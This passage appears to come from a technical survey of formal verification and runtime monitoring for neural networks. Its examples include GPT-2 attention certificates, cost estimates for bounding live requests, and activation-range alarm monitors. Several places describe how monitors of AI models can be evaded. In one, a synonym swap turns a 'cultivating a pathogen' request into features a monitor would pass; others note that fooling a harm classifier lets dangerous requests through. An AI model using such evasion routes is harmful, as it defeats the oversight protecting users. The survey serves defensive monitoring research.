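CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour images, and TinyImageNet has 200. Training the normal-width CIFAR-10 network to withstand changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers its standard accuracy by 26 percentage points. The resulting network leaves few cases undecided, but it misclassifies more than 40% of images even without an attack. Commercial operators are unlikely to accept such a loss.

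Widening the network trained for changes of 2/255 raised its standard accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy by nearly six points. The wide network may still be as robust as the normal one, or more so, because the verifier left some images unsolved. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.3%, if every unsolved image is vulnerable, and 74.6%, if every unsolved image is robust. The normal network's range is 66.0% to 72.6%.

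Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks remained unsolved. Those tasks alone used nearly 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

### Memory runs out before the weights do

Bounding a network takes much more memory than running it. CROWN needs memory for the weights and for the coefficient matrices it carries backward through the layers. In tests by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, one CROWN calculation for a fully connected network with more than 100 million weights peaked at 16.7 GB, although the weights fill only about half a gigabyte. For a network of the same width but half the depth, the peak was 3.8 GB, so doubling the depth more than quadrupled the memory.

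Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds using two of the methods that companies use to split large models across many GPUs for training. One of these, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices. With two GPUs, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB for a network with one very wide hidden layer. But in deeper networks, their program falls back on interval arithmetic for some of the ranges, which causes the much looser bounds described earlier.

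The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only while computing that layer. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds match those from a single GPU exactly. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. The reduction is limited because every GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. A third common approach, which gives each GPU its own group of layers, does not suit CROWN because each backward pass must go through all the layers.

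Splitting the weights saves little memory once branching begins, because the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN then take up most of it. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB when the program handled 4,096 parts of the admissible set at once. One of the competition's vision transformers has only 0.3 MB of weights but needed about 1 GB for 78 parts.

The same scheme is hard to apply to GPT-2 small because it needs so much memory. The model has 3,072 feed-forward neurons per token in each of its twelve blocks. Suppose a program keeps one slope for every pair of a neuron and an earlier neuron that can influence it. For a 20-token prompt there are 66 pairs of blocks and 210 pairs of tokens, so the program needs 66 × 210 × 3,072², or about 131 billion slopes. At four bytes each, they would fill more than 500 GB before any branching, not counting attention. Sharing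 slopes among neurons reduces the memory but loosens the bounds. Dividing the slopes among GPUs would keep the bounds tight, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this the most important next step.

### Certifying attention patterns in GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses another approach for models of GPT-2's size, examining what the attention heads do as well as what the model outputs. Researchers often describe a head by the tokens it attends to, such as an earlier copy of the current word. The paper examines whether such a description remains true when the numbers representing the input tokens all vary within a small box.

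The method describes a set of activations with shared unknowns α₁, α₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. An ordinary zonotope writes every activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of these unknowns. The paper uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, which also allow equations between the unknowns and products of them, and the products are useful for attention scores. In the earlier example, x = t and y = −t, and the two planes above the saddle each gave an upper bound of 3. Here t is one of the unknowns, α, so xy is exactly −α². Since α² lies between 0 and 1, the upper bound is 0, which is the true maximum.

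In general, the difference between two attention scores is a quadratic in the unknowns, with a constant c, linear coefficients a_k and a symmetric matrix H of quadratic coefficients. Its maximum is at most

c + Σ |a_k| + Σ max(0, H_kk) + Σ 2|H_kl|,

where the last sum runs over pairs k < l. The formula needs no search. It can still be loose, because it maximizes each term separately.

The equations let the method use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first token's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. The first and third weights use at least 0.7 of the total, so the second cannot exceed 0.3, and the first token always gets the most attention. The ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

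The method answers three kinds of query about a head:

- Top-k stability: do the same k tokens always receive the most attention?
- Evidence mass: do certain chosen tokens always receive at least a given share of the attention?
- Attention entropy: how concentrated or spread out can the attention become? Entropy is −Σ a_j log a_j, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the weight.

An attention head can pass one query and fail another. On 30 test sequences, ten of the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer passed all three queries. One of the remaining two always gave enough weight to the chosen tokens, but its most-attended token could change. The other kept the same most-attended token, but the spread of its attention could vary too much.

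### How the guarantee weakens with depth

Multiplying activations makes their descriptions grow quickly. Two activations with 100 terms each give a product with up to 10,000 terms, and multiplying two such products gives up to 100 million. A program can keep the largest terms and enclose the rest in a box, but for pretrained models this becomes impractical after about one layer.

For later layers, the method therefore replaces all the preceding blocks with their linear approximation at the actual input. In GPT-2, it keeps the 128 directions of change with the largest effect. One remainder per token has to cover the other directions and the error of the linear approximation.

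The following results are for the top-k query with k = 1. The attacks used random sampling and gradient search, and no method could certify more than the share that survived them.

| Model and layer | Certified | Survived attack | Basis for the error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | Proof |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | Sampled estimate with a safety factor |
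| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | 41.1% | 90.9% | Sampled estimate with a safety factor |

In the first layer, the method certifies nearly everything that survives the attack, compared with about three-fifths in the second layer and less than half in GPT-2 medium. The paper attributes the decline in GPT-2 medium to the model's greater width. The calculation keeps 128 of 8,192 directions (1.6%) in GPT-2 medium, compared with 2.1% in GPT-2 small, so more of the change falls into the remainder. GPT-2 medium also took about 45 minutes per sample.

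Unlike a dual bound, the multi-layer results are not proofs, because the program estimates the error of the linear approximation by sampling inputs. It then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, which is 2 for end-to-end results on GPT-2. If an unsampled input has an error larger than this scaled estimate, the certificate may be false. The attacks found no false certificate in 450 combinations of input and box size, which is encouraging but cannot rule one out. The method also has a proven limit on the error, but it is far looser. On a small four-layer transformer, it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Using the proven limit would probably eliminate many of the multi-layer certificates.

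Certified coverage also varies greatly between heads in the same layer. An earlier study identified two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small that attend to repeated words. When every number in the input could change by 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence. At 0.002, it certified neither head on any sentence. Certifying several heads together is harder. At 0.002, a different pair of heads were certified together on 54 of the 60 sentences, and adding a third head reduced this to 45.

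Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% as large as the smallest change that replaces one token with another, so these boxes contain no alternative wording. To cover real rewordings, the paper also built sets spanning five paraphrases of a sentence for BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Both heads it tested had passed all three queries on the small box, but on the paraphrase sets the top-1 certified rate was between 43% and 57% for one head and between 0% and 57% for the other.

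### Verifying a deep model block by block

If a model is too deep to bound at once, a program could verify each block separately. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proposes this for checking interpretable replacement networks, which re-express a model's activations as a short list of active features with readable labels that someone might use to monitor the model. In one of the paper's examples, the features for a request suggest "cultivating a pathogen", but after a synonym replacement they suggest workplace culture, so a monitor based on the features would let the request pass.

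Ladner and Althoff bound how far a replacement network's output can differ from the output it is meant to reproduce. They do this for every layer of GPT-2 and for replacement networks of other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each calculation passes through only a shallow part of the model, so the full model's parameter count hardly matters, but the result covers only that part.

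Retraining a replacement network for GPT-2's sixth layer to make it easier to verify lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%. This training leaves the language model unchanged, so it avoids the accuracy loss seen in the image classifiers. But an input's 20 most active features included only two or three that the verifier could guarantee would remain in the top 20.

The proofs for individual blocks can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if each block's output box fits inside the box on which the next block was verified. This is difficult because the boxes tend to grow. If each computed box were 1.5 times as wide as the last, a box would be 130 times its original width after 12 blocks and about 11 million times after 40. Ladner and Althoff avoid this growth for now by building each layer's box around activations from sampled rewordings. They report that the sixth layer's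 box is still about five times too small to join the proofs.

A tighter verifier could solve only part of the problem, because GPT-2 is sensitive to rewording. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. No valid bound can certify that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

Other researchers are looking for better ways to describe the sets. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, as part of the work behind NeuralSAT. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose everything a network can compute. As the title suggests, the aim is to find shapes that work for larger language models.

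### Longer texts and whole answers

Longer texts require more computation and give a change more ways to spread. The number of attention scores in a transformer grows with the square of the text's length. Ataei's tighter certificate for a single head already took minutes at the thirteenth token. The GPT-2 tests in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also use short texts. The 8,192 directions in GPT-2 medium correspond to 1,024 numbers for each of eight tokens.

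*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) perturbs only the 64 numbers that represent one token, so the number of perturbed dimensions stays fixed as the token's distance from the output varies. Most of its tests use recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and update a fixed-size state. For the GRU, one such network, the time for a zonotope calculation grew roughly in proportion to this distance, from 0.09 seconds at 16 steps to 0.95 seconds at 128 and 8.3 seconds at 1,024.

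The bounds deteriorated much faster than the computing time grew. At 1,024 steps, the provable change was less than a tenth as large as when the token was next to the output in all 50 test documents. For the LSTM, a related type of network, it was still at least a tenth as large in 24% of the documents.

Simple interval bounds stayed much tighter on Mamba, a newer recurrent design. Each step multiplies each number in Mamba's state by its own non-negative factor. When the factors are fixed, interval arithmetic computes this step exactly, because no number affects another. A model's architecture can therefore affect its bounds more than the length of the text does.

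For language models, computing time also multiplies with the length of the answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests certificates that GPT-2 small's predicted next token stays the same throughout the box. Each certificate takes about 18 seconds. The certified rate is about 90% when the predicted token has to score higher than only a limited set of rivals, but 40% when it has to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The 40% rate is for changes of up to 0.002 and a safety factor of 2. Lowering the factor to 1.5 would raise the rate to 54%, so coverage depends heavily on how much error the operator assumes the sampling missed.

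A 500-token answer would need 500 certificates. At 18 seconds each, they would take 2.5 hours, if the time per token did not increase as the text grew. That is five times OpenAI's 30-minute target for issuing an alert, even though the model is far smaller than any OpenAI deploys. Several machines could certify different tokens at once, but this would not reduce the total computation.

Coverage is a bigger obstacle than time. If the certificates succeeded independently, each would need a success rate of about 99.86% for an even chance of certifying all 500 tokens. A monitor does not need every token to stay the same, and a bound on one harm score might be easier to prove, but that bound would still have to pass through the same blocks.

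## Ways to make a bound cheap enough to run on live requests

Certifying every token of an answer takes hours even for GPT-2 small. But much of the computation for a tight dual bound goes into finding good multipliers, and evaluating the bound for given multipliers takes far less. By weak duality, bad multipliers make the bound loose but never false, so an operator can search for multipliers before a request arrives or use an unverified program to find them.

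α-CROWN gives an idea of the possible saving. Improving its slopes for T steps takes T full backward passes, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes one last CROWN pass that then computes the bound with the improved slopes. If the slopes came from elsewhere, only that last pass would remain. With 20 steps, that means one pass instead of 21. On the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, the added compute would fall from about 115% to 5.5%, not counting the work of computing ranges for the hidden neurons.

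### Multipliers predicted by a second network

Multipliers found for one request remain valid for the next, but they may give a loose bound. In the two-neuron example, suppose a new request moves the range of x₁ from [−1, 1] to [0, 2]. Both ReLU inputs now lie in [−1, 3], and the true maximum is 4. The old multipliers, (½, ½), give a bound of 5, compared with 4.5 for the best multipliers for the new set, (¾, ¾), and 6 for zero multipliers. The program must still recompute the ranges, because the old ones could make the bound false.

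If the range of x₁ is centred at c, with c between −2 and 2, the best value for both multipliers is (2 + c)/4. A program could learn this rule from past requests and skip the search.

*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) trains a second network to predict the multipliers for an image classifier's dual bound. The second network reads the classifier's activations and the image's label, and outputs a full set of multipliers. Training adjusts both networks together to lower a weighted sum of the classification loss and log(1 + D), where D is the dual bound with the predicted multipliers. This makes the classifier easier to verify and the second network better at verifying it. For each new image, the program computes interval ranges during the forward pass, runs the second network and evaluates D once. The total time grows only in proportion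 to the size of the network.

The table compares zero multipliers, which give the interval bound, with the better of two designs for the second network. Each row describes a separately trained classifier.

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Multipliers | Error on unchanged images | Error under attack | Proven limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | Zero | 1.29% | 3.08% | 5.00% |
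| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | Predicted | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Zero | 24.80% | 38.03% | 45.92% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Predicted | 16.59% | 33.14% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Zero | 60.12% | 69.32% | 72.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Predicted | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |

With predicted multipliers, both the proven limit and the error under attack are lower in all three cases. The gap between them shrinks only for the digits, from 1.9 to 1.6 percentage points, and grows slightly for the other two. Predicted multipliers therefore seem to have helped much more by producing better classifiers than by tightening the bounds.

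The predicted multipliers were also not always close to the best ones. On what appears to be the same house-number classifier, a full verification lowered the proven limit from 41.52% to 37.56%, about half of the way to the error under attack. On the digit classifier, the predicted multipliers already matched the full verification. Dvijotham and colleagues got nearly optimal bounds on digit images when they improved the multipliers for 15 milliseconds per image.

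These classifiers have only four layers, and training them for verification made them less accurate. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the main comparison misclassified 51% of unchanged images, compared with 26% after ordinary training. The proven limit for the ordinarily trained classifiers was 100%, so the method proved nothing about them. An operator who cannot retrain a large model should expect a proven limit closer to 100%.

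CROWN is also a stronger baseline than zero multipliers. It chooses multipliers by a fixed rule, (2 + c)/4 in the example, so a learned rule is worth having only if it does better in about the same time. The experiments did not make this comparison.

One advantage of learned multipliers over learned harm scores is that an attacker who fools the network that predicts the multipliers can only loosen the bound. This may cause a false alarm, but it can't let a dangerous request through, as fooling a harm classifier can.

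### Dual predictors for power grids

Power-grid operators repeatedly solve similar optimization problems as demand changes, which makes the solutions easier to predict. *Optimization Learning* (2025) proposes pairing two predictors, one that outputs a workable plan for the grid and another that outputs multipliers used to bound how much better any other plan could be. Together they would give an answer and a check on its quality within milliseconds, much as L and U do for a monitor.

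Many of these problems are conic programs, whose multipliers must satisfy equations that a neural network's output almost never satisfies exactly. In *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024) solve this by having the network predict only some of the multipliers. Their method moves the predictions to allowed values, then computes the remaining multipliers so that the equations hold. They prove that this completion gives the tightest possible bound for the predicted multipliers.

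When every variable has a finite range, the completion is a simple formula. Recall the problem of maximizing x subject to 3x ≤ 6, with x between 0 and 10. For any multiplier y ≥ 0, the completed bound is

6y + 10·max(0, 1 − 3y).

A prediction of 0.3 gives 2.8, 0.4 gives 2.4, and the best value, ⅓, gives 2. Ataei uses the same remedy to repair the output of an inexact solver. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for power-flow problems, notes that all variables in its formulations have finite ranges. Neural network verifiers already compute such a range for every neuron.

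The predictor can train directly on the bound, without solved examples. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck report bounds within 0.5% of the optimum on average for linear and nonlinear conic problems, computed 1,000 times as fast as with commercial solvers.

These results are far better than those for image classifiers, but they measure the distance to the optimum of a convex problem. In network verification, the convex problem is only a relaxation, so even a perfect predictor would return 3 in the original two-neuron example, where the true maximum is 2.

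The approach might suit Ataei's conic certificate, whose relaxation is tight but takes a median of 22 seconds per attention head to solve. If a predictor made this 1,000 times faster, all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about three seconds. That speedup is a guess, since prompts may vary much more than a grid's demand does from hour to hour, and the predictor would have to output multipliers for a matrix with almost a thousand rows.

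### Reusing certificates for similar requests and new model versions

A monitor can also reuse a proof. Suppose someone has proved that every set of activations in a region R at layer k leads to a safe output. When a request arrives, the monitor computes ranges only up to layer k. If the ranges at layer k lie inside R, the request is safe and the monitor can skip the later layers.

In the two-neuron example with a threshold of 2.5, R could be the set where y₁ and y₂ are both at most 1.2, which guarantees f ≤ 2.4. If a request has x₁ between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, neither y₁ nor y₂ exceeds 1.1, so two comparisons are enough to clear the request.

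*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to image classifiers, where different images and different changes to them can lead to overlapping sets of activations. It works best when many checks are similar. In a language model, the ranges for a new prompt would have to fit inside R in every dimension. If each of GPT-2 small's 768 activations for a token had an independent 99.9% chance of fitting, all of them would fit 46% of the time. If each had a 99% chance, they would almost never all fit. The monitor could store more regions, but each one needs its own proof.

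Updating a model invalidates its old proofs, but their structure may still be reusable. Suppose fine-tuning changes the first neuron's input from x₁ + x₂ to 1.1x₁ + x₂. The three-part split from the original example still works, so the program needs only three short calculations, with no new search, to get the new bounds of 2, 2.1 and 2.1. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) uses a related method, reusing regions from one network's proofs for versions of that network with rounded or pruned weights. This makes it faster to update stored proofs after a model changes, but it does not help with a live request that no stored proof covers.

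### Stored proofs that a small program checks

Branch and bound produces a proof in the form of a tree. A checker only has to confirm that the leaves cover the whole admissible set and that the bound on each leaf is correct.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, make a verifier output such proofs. For each leaf, the proof lists multipliers that combine the leaf's inequalities into a contradiction. In the two-neuron example, f = 2x₁ on the leaf where both ReLUs are on. To show that f cannot reach 2.5 there, the checker multiplies x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 and gets f ≤ 2, which contradicts f ≥ 2.5. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2026), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, work on a common proof format so that one checker can check proofs from several verifiers.

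Checking can still be slow when the tree is large. β-CROWN averaged 208,000 parts on the Base network, and a binary tree of that size has about 104,000 leaves. At β-CROWN's half a millisecond per part, checking the leaves would take 52 seconds. A checker that evaluates each bound only once should be faster, but probably not fast enough to run before a token is released. Each proof also covers only one admissible set, so a new request usually needs a new proof.

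The greater benefit is that an operator could rely on the checker alone. Verifiers are large programs that change often, and some gave dozens of wrong answers in the 2026 competition. A checker can be small enough for people to verify its code. The operator could then accept proofs from any source, including a verifier written by an AI system.

Checking a claimed violation only requires running the network, but rounding complicates the check. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for rounding, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation that existed only within the tolerance, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the organizers have used a violation to penalize another tool's proof only if it meets the exact specification. A deployed checker needs a similar rule for cases very close to the limit.

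### Verifying the region just ahead of a machine

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) comes closest to a working version of the monitor considered here. Its monitor verifies a neural network over a small region at every control step while a machine is running. In the test case, one satellite approaches another and has to stay inside a safe zone.

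The network they verify is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state of the satellite. B must be at least zero at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and non-decreasing along the satellite's motion wherever B = 0. If all three hold, a satellite that starts safely can never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to decrease through zero on the way.

Proving these conditions for all states can take hours. At each step, the monitor checks only those states that the satellite could soon reach:

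1. It takes the current position and velocity, and uses the known limits on thrust to compute a region that contains every state reachable within a chosen time.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor clears the step.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0.
4. It finds which ReLUs are on at that point. As long as these stay the same, B is linear and the conditions are linear inequalities, which are easy to check. The monitor then moves on to neighbouring areas where one ReLU differs, until it has checked the whole boundary inside the region.
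5. If a check fails, a backup controller can take over.

The monitor needs no information about how the main controller works, but it must predict far enough ahead to allow for its own computing time. Suppose measurements arrive every 0.1 seconds and a safe stop takes 2 seconds. Each result may take up to 0.1 seconds to compute and must remain valid for another 0.1 seconds, until the next result is ready. The region must therefore cover 2.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if it predicts this far ahead and finishes every check before the next measurement.

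The table gives the average time per step. One control step is 0.1 seconds, so 200 steps cover 20 seconds of flight.

| Barrier network | Verification over all states | Monitor, 40 steps ahead | Monitor, 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Safe, 50 s | 2.5 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Safe, 253 s | 2.7 ms | 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16, runs without a warning | No answer after 2 hours | 2.8 ms | 4.0 ms |
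| 8 layers of 16, runs with a warning | No answer after 2 hours | 6.2 ms | 7.8 ms |
| 16 layers of 16, runs without a warning | Unsafe, 6 s | 3.1 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 16 layers of 16, runs with a warning | Unsafe, 6 s | 6.5 ms | 8.9 ms |

The average check time stayed below 16 milliseconds across all tests, well within the 100-millisecond control step. But the soundness proof requires every check to finish in time, and an average cannot establish that. Checks take longest near the boundary of the safe zone, where the monitor has many small areas to examine and a delay matters most.

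The largest network fails verification over all states, but when the monitor looked 40 steps ahead, it found a problem in only 5 of 323 runs. When it looked 200 steps ahead, it found problems in 181 runs. A specification that is false in general can therefore hold in every state the machine is about to reach, and a local check can clear those cases.

The monitor checks linear regions one by one and does not use dual bounds. Its soundness proof would still hold if a dual bound replaced this check, because the proof requires only that every "clear" verdict be correct. A loose bound would cause more warnings.

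The satellite is a favourable case because six numbers describe its state and known physics limits where it can go. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10¹² points to cover all six dimensions, but only about 100 to follow one path. Covering the region the monitor checks would take a number of points between these two. The largest barrier network has 256 neurons, less than a tenth of the number in a single feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small for each token.

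### Bounding only a small detector

Another way to save computation is to leave the large model out of the proof and bound only a small detector. The model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the detector takes that list as input.

The competition benchmark safeNLP has this form, and its designers suggest using verified classifiers of this kind as filters for larger systems. It has two detectors, one for users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one for medical queries. A language model called Sentence-BERT represents each sentence as a point in 30-dimensional space, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the point. To build an admissible set, the designers reworded a sentence in many ways, by changing characters and words and by having another language model rephrase it. They then took the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier has to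 prove that the detector classifies every point in the box correctly.

The network has only about 4,200 weights and constants. Because it has a single hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for its hidden neurons, and one backward pass completes the bound. Together these steps take about 12,000 multiplications, a small fraction of what Cunningham and colleagues estimate for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B.

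The competition used 1,080 of these boxes, with a limit of 20 seconds each. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, proving 418 and finding violations in the other 662. SuperSimple proved 161, about two-fifths of the provable cases, using quick bounds without branching. α,β-CROWN took about 0.13 seconds on many of the easy proofs and about a second on many harder ones. These times exclude the 5.6 seconds it needs to start, since a live monitor would keep the program loaded. Even on these tiny networks, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties for incorrect results and nnenum received 54.

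Verification at this scale is nearly solved, but 61% of the boxes contain a violation, so no better bound can verify them as safe. Many of these violations may not correspond to any real sentence, because most of the infinitely many points in a box do not represent text.

*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2025) calls this mismatch between regions of space and meanings the embedding gap. The gap also causes errors in the other direction, when a box contains sentences that do not belong there. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If this rephrasing falls inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the detector will misclassify it.

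Casadio and colleagues found that small ball-shaped regions around known sentences are easy to verify but contain few new sentences with the same meaning, and that enlarging the balls to contain more makes them harder to verify. Boxes built from rewordings did better on both counts, partly because of their size and partly because their shape fits the meaning more closely. Rotating the boxes to follow the points improves the fit further. Training the detector against the worst points in such boxes also made it easier to verify than standard robust training did.

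This kind of bound has a narrow use on live traffic, since the operator can run the detector directly on the current request and any list of rewordings. The bound also covers the embeddings in between, which matters if an attacker may have used a rewording that is missing from the list but still falls inside the box. The proof starts from Sentence-BERT's embeddings, so it doesn't guarantee that an unlisted rewording will fall inside the box. Similarly, a bound on a probe of a large model's activations is quick to compute, but proving which activations a set of prompts can produce requires a bound through the model itself.

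### Running the bound only on flagged cases

If a bound has to pass through the whole model, the operator can still reserve it for a few cases. Suppose a probe reads every token and flags 0.1% of them, and the bound takes 18 seconds, as the next-token certificates for GPT-2 small did. The average cost is then

0.001 × 18 seconds = 18 milliseconds per token.

One machine running the bound could keep up with about 56 tokens per second. If the model produced a token every 20 milliseconds and ran on similar hardware, the monitor would add 90% to the computing time. To keep the increase to 5%, the probe would have to flag no more than one token in 18,000.

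The average also doesn't show how long individual answers would be delayed. If flags were independent, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one. Each flag would delay the answer by 18 seconds. The operator could avoid the wait by showing the text before checking it, but a harmful answer would then reach the user before the check was finished.

When the bound runs only on tokens that the probe flags, it can reduce false alarms, but the number of misses depends entirely on the probe. Suppose 100 of a million tokens violate the specification, and the probe flags 1,000 tokens, including 90 of the violations. A sound bound will not clear any of those 90. If it clears 40% of the other 910, it removes 364 false alarms. The 10 violations that the probe did not flag still get through, however good the bound is.

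The bound may also clear fewer flagged cases than its average rate suggests. The probe flags tokens with high scores, and if the bound covers a similar quantity, those cases have the least room between the true maximum and the threshold. An operator should measure the certified rate on flagged traffic before deciding whether the bound is worth its computing time.

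## Alarm limits built from ranges of normal activations

Computing a bound takes seconds while a user waits, even if it is done only for flagged cases. An operator can instead do the slow work before deployment, by running the model on normal data, recording its activations and setting limits that enclose them. At runtime the monitor only compares the current activations with the stored limits and raises an alarm if they fall outside. The operator therefore does not need to define harm or collect harmful examples. However, the monitor can raise false alarms on harmless requests that produce unusual activations, and it can miss harmful requests whose activations stay within the limits.

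Dual bounds can help set the alarm limits, but the earliest monitors of this kind did not use them. Researchers tested these monitors on small image classifiers, so the error rates below don't indicate how well they would work on large language models.

### On/off patterns with a margin

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each ReLU in a layer near the output is on or off. After training, they run the training images through the network and store, for each class, the patterns of all correctly classified images. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

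Because a layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, many normal images produce one that is not on the list. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons (the number of differing neurons is the Hamming distance). If the stored pattern is 001 and γ = 1, the monitor also accepts 000, 011 and 101. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, it accepts 821 patterns for each stored one, including the stored pattern itself.

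Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact format for large sets of on/off strings. Lookup time is proportional to the number of neurons, but the format becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For traffic signs, they monitored only the quarter of the layer's 84 neurons with the most influence on the class score.

| Task | Margin γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms where the classifier was wrong |
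|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The digit classifier was wrong on 1.19% of the images. Multiplying the last two columns shows that the monitor with no margin caught about 69% of these errors and raised false alarms on 6.8% of all images. With γ = 2, false alarms fell to 0.4% of all images, but the monitor caught only 16% of the errors. The percentages for stop signs are consistent with a test on only 240 images. That would mean the monitor raised 79 alarms with no margin, eight of them on misclassified images, and 11 alarms with γ = 3, six of them on misclassified images.

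Cheng and colleagues point out that every alarm is genuine in the sense that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern. The classifier's answer can still be correct, and with γ = 2 it was correct for about two-thirds of the alarms on digits.

### Boxes around clusters of activations

An on/off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron is on. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores ranges of values instead. For each class, it clusters the activations of correctly classified training images and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box. The monitor accepts the network's answer if the current activations lie inside at least one box for the predicted class.

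Clustering removes empty space from the boxes. Suppose two neurons have activations near (1, 9) for half the normal images in a class and near (9, 1) for the other half. A single box would run from 1 to 9 in both dimensions and accept (5, 5), which is far from both groups, while a small box around each group would reject it.

Henzinger and colleagues created unfamiliar inputs by training classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and testing them on every class. The four datasets covered digits, clothing, small colour photographs and German traffic signs. Checking an image took less than a millisecond on a laptop. For 10,000 digits, boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, while an on/off monitor on one layer took 17 seconds. On a larger network with an 84-neuron layer, the on/off monitor ran out of memory while it was being built.

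The paper plots its error rates without listing them, but it reports that enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms on the test images for a classifier that knew five of the ten digits. Traffic signs needed wider boxes from the start because the training set had fewer than 1,000 images per class, too few to cover the normal variation. Octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds on one layer. They caught fewer unfamiliar digits and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers.

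The number of clusters determines how tightly the boxes fit. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure the fit by laying a grid over the single large box and counting the cells that the small boxes touch. In their example, five points give a grid of 25 cells, and two small boxes touch seven of them, or 28%. An operator can add clusters until doing so barely reduces this share.

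A second set of boxes is built from the images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an answer if the activations lie only in a box of correct cases, reports uncertainty if they lie in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. Frequent uncertainty indicates that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues tested 480 such monitors on a digit classifier, using 10,000 digits as normal inputs and 10,000 pictures of clothing as anomalies. With few clusters, the monitors raised very few false alarms but missed many of the clothing images. Using more clusters caught many more of them, but if every cluster contained a single image, each box would be a single point and the monitor would flag every new image, including normal ones. The best settings varied between classes and the best layer to monitor varied between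 datasets, so an operator has to find both by testing.

### Using bounds to widen the limits

A later monitor used bounds to address false alarms. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) reports that small changes, such as shifts in lighting, set off too many alarms when activation monitors were tried on a vehicle on a laboratory race track. He considers a false-alarm rate of around 1% unacceptable for driving.

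Cheng's remedy is to replace each training example with a small set of possible inputs. For each example, the program computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every monitored neuron's value, valid for all changes of at most Δ per coordinate. It then widens the neuron's stored range to include l and u. For an on/off monitor, it records "on" if l is above the neuron's threshold, "off" if u is at or below it, and "either" otherwise. Cheng also describes monitors that divide each neuron's values into four intervals and accept every interval that overlaps the range from l to u.

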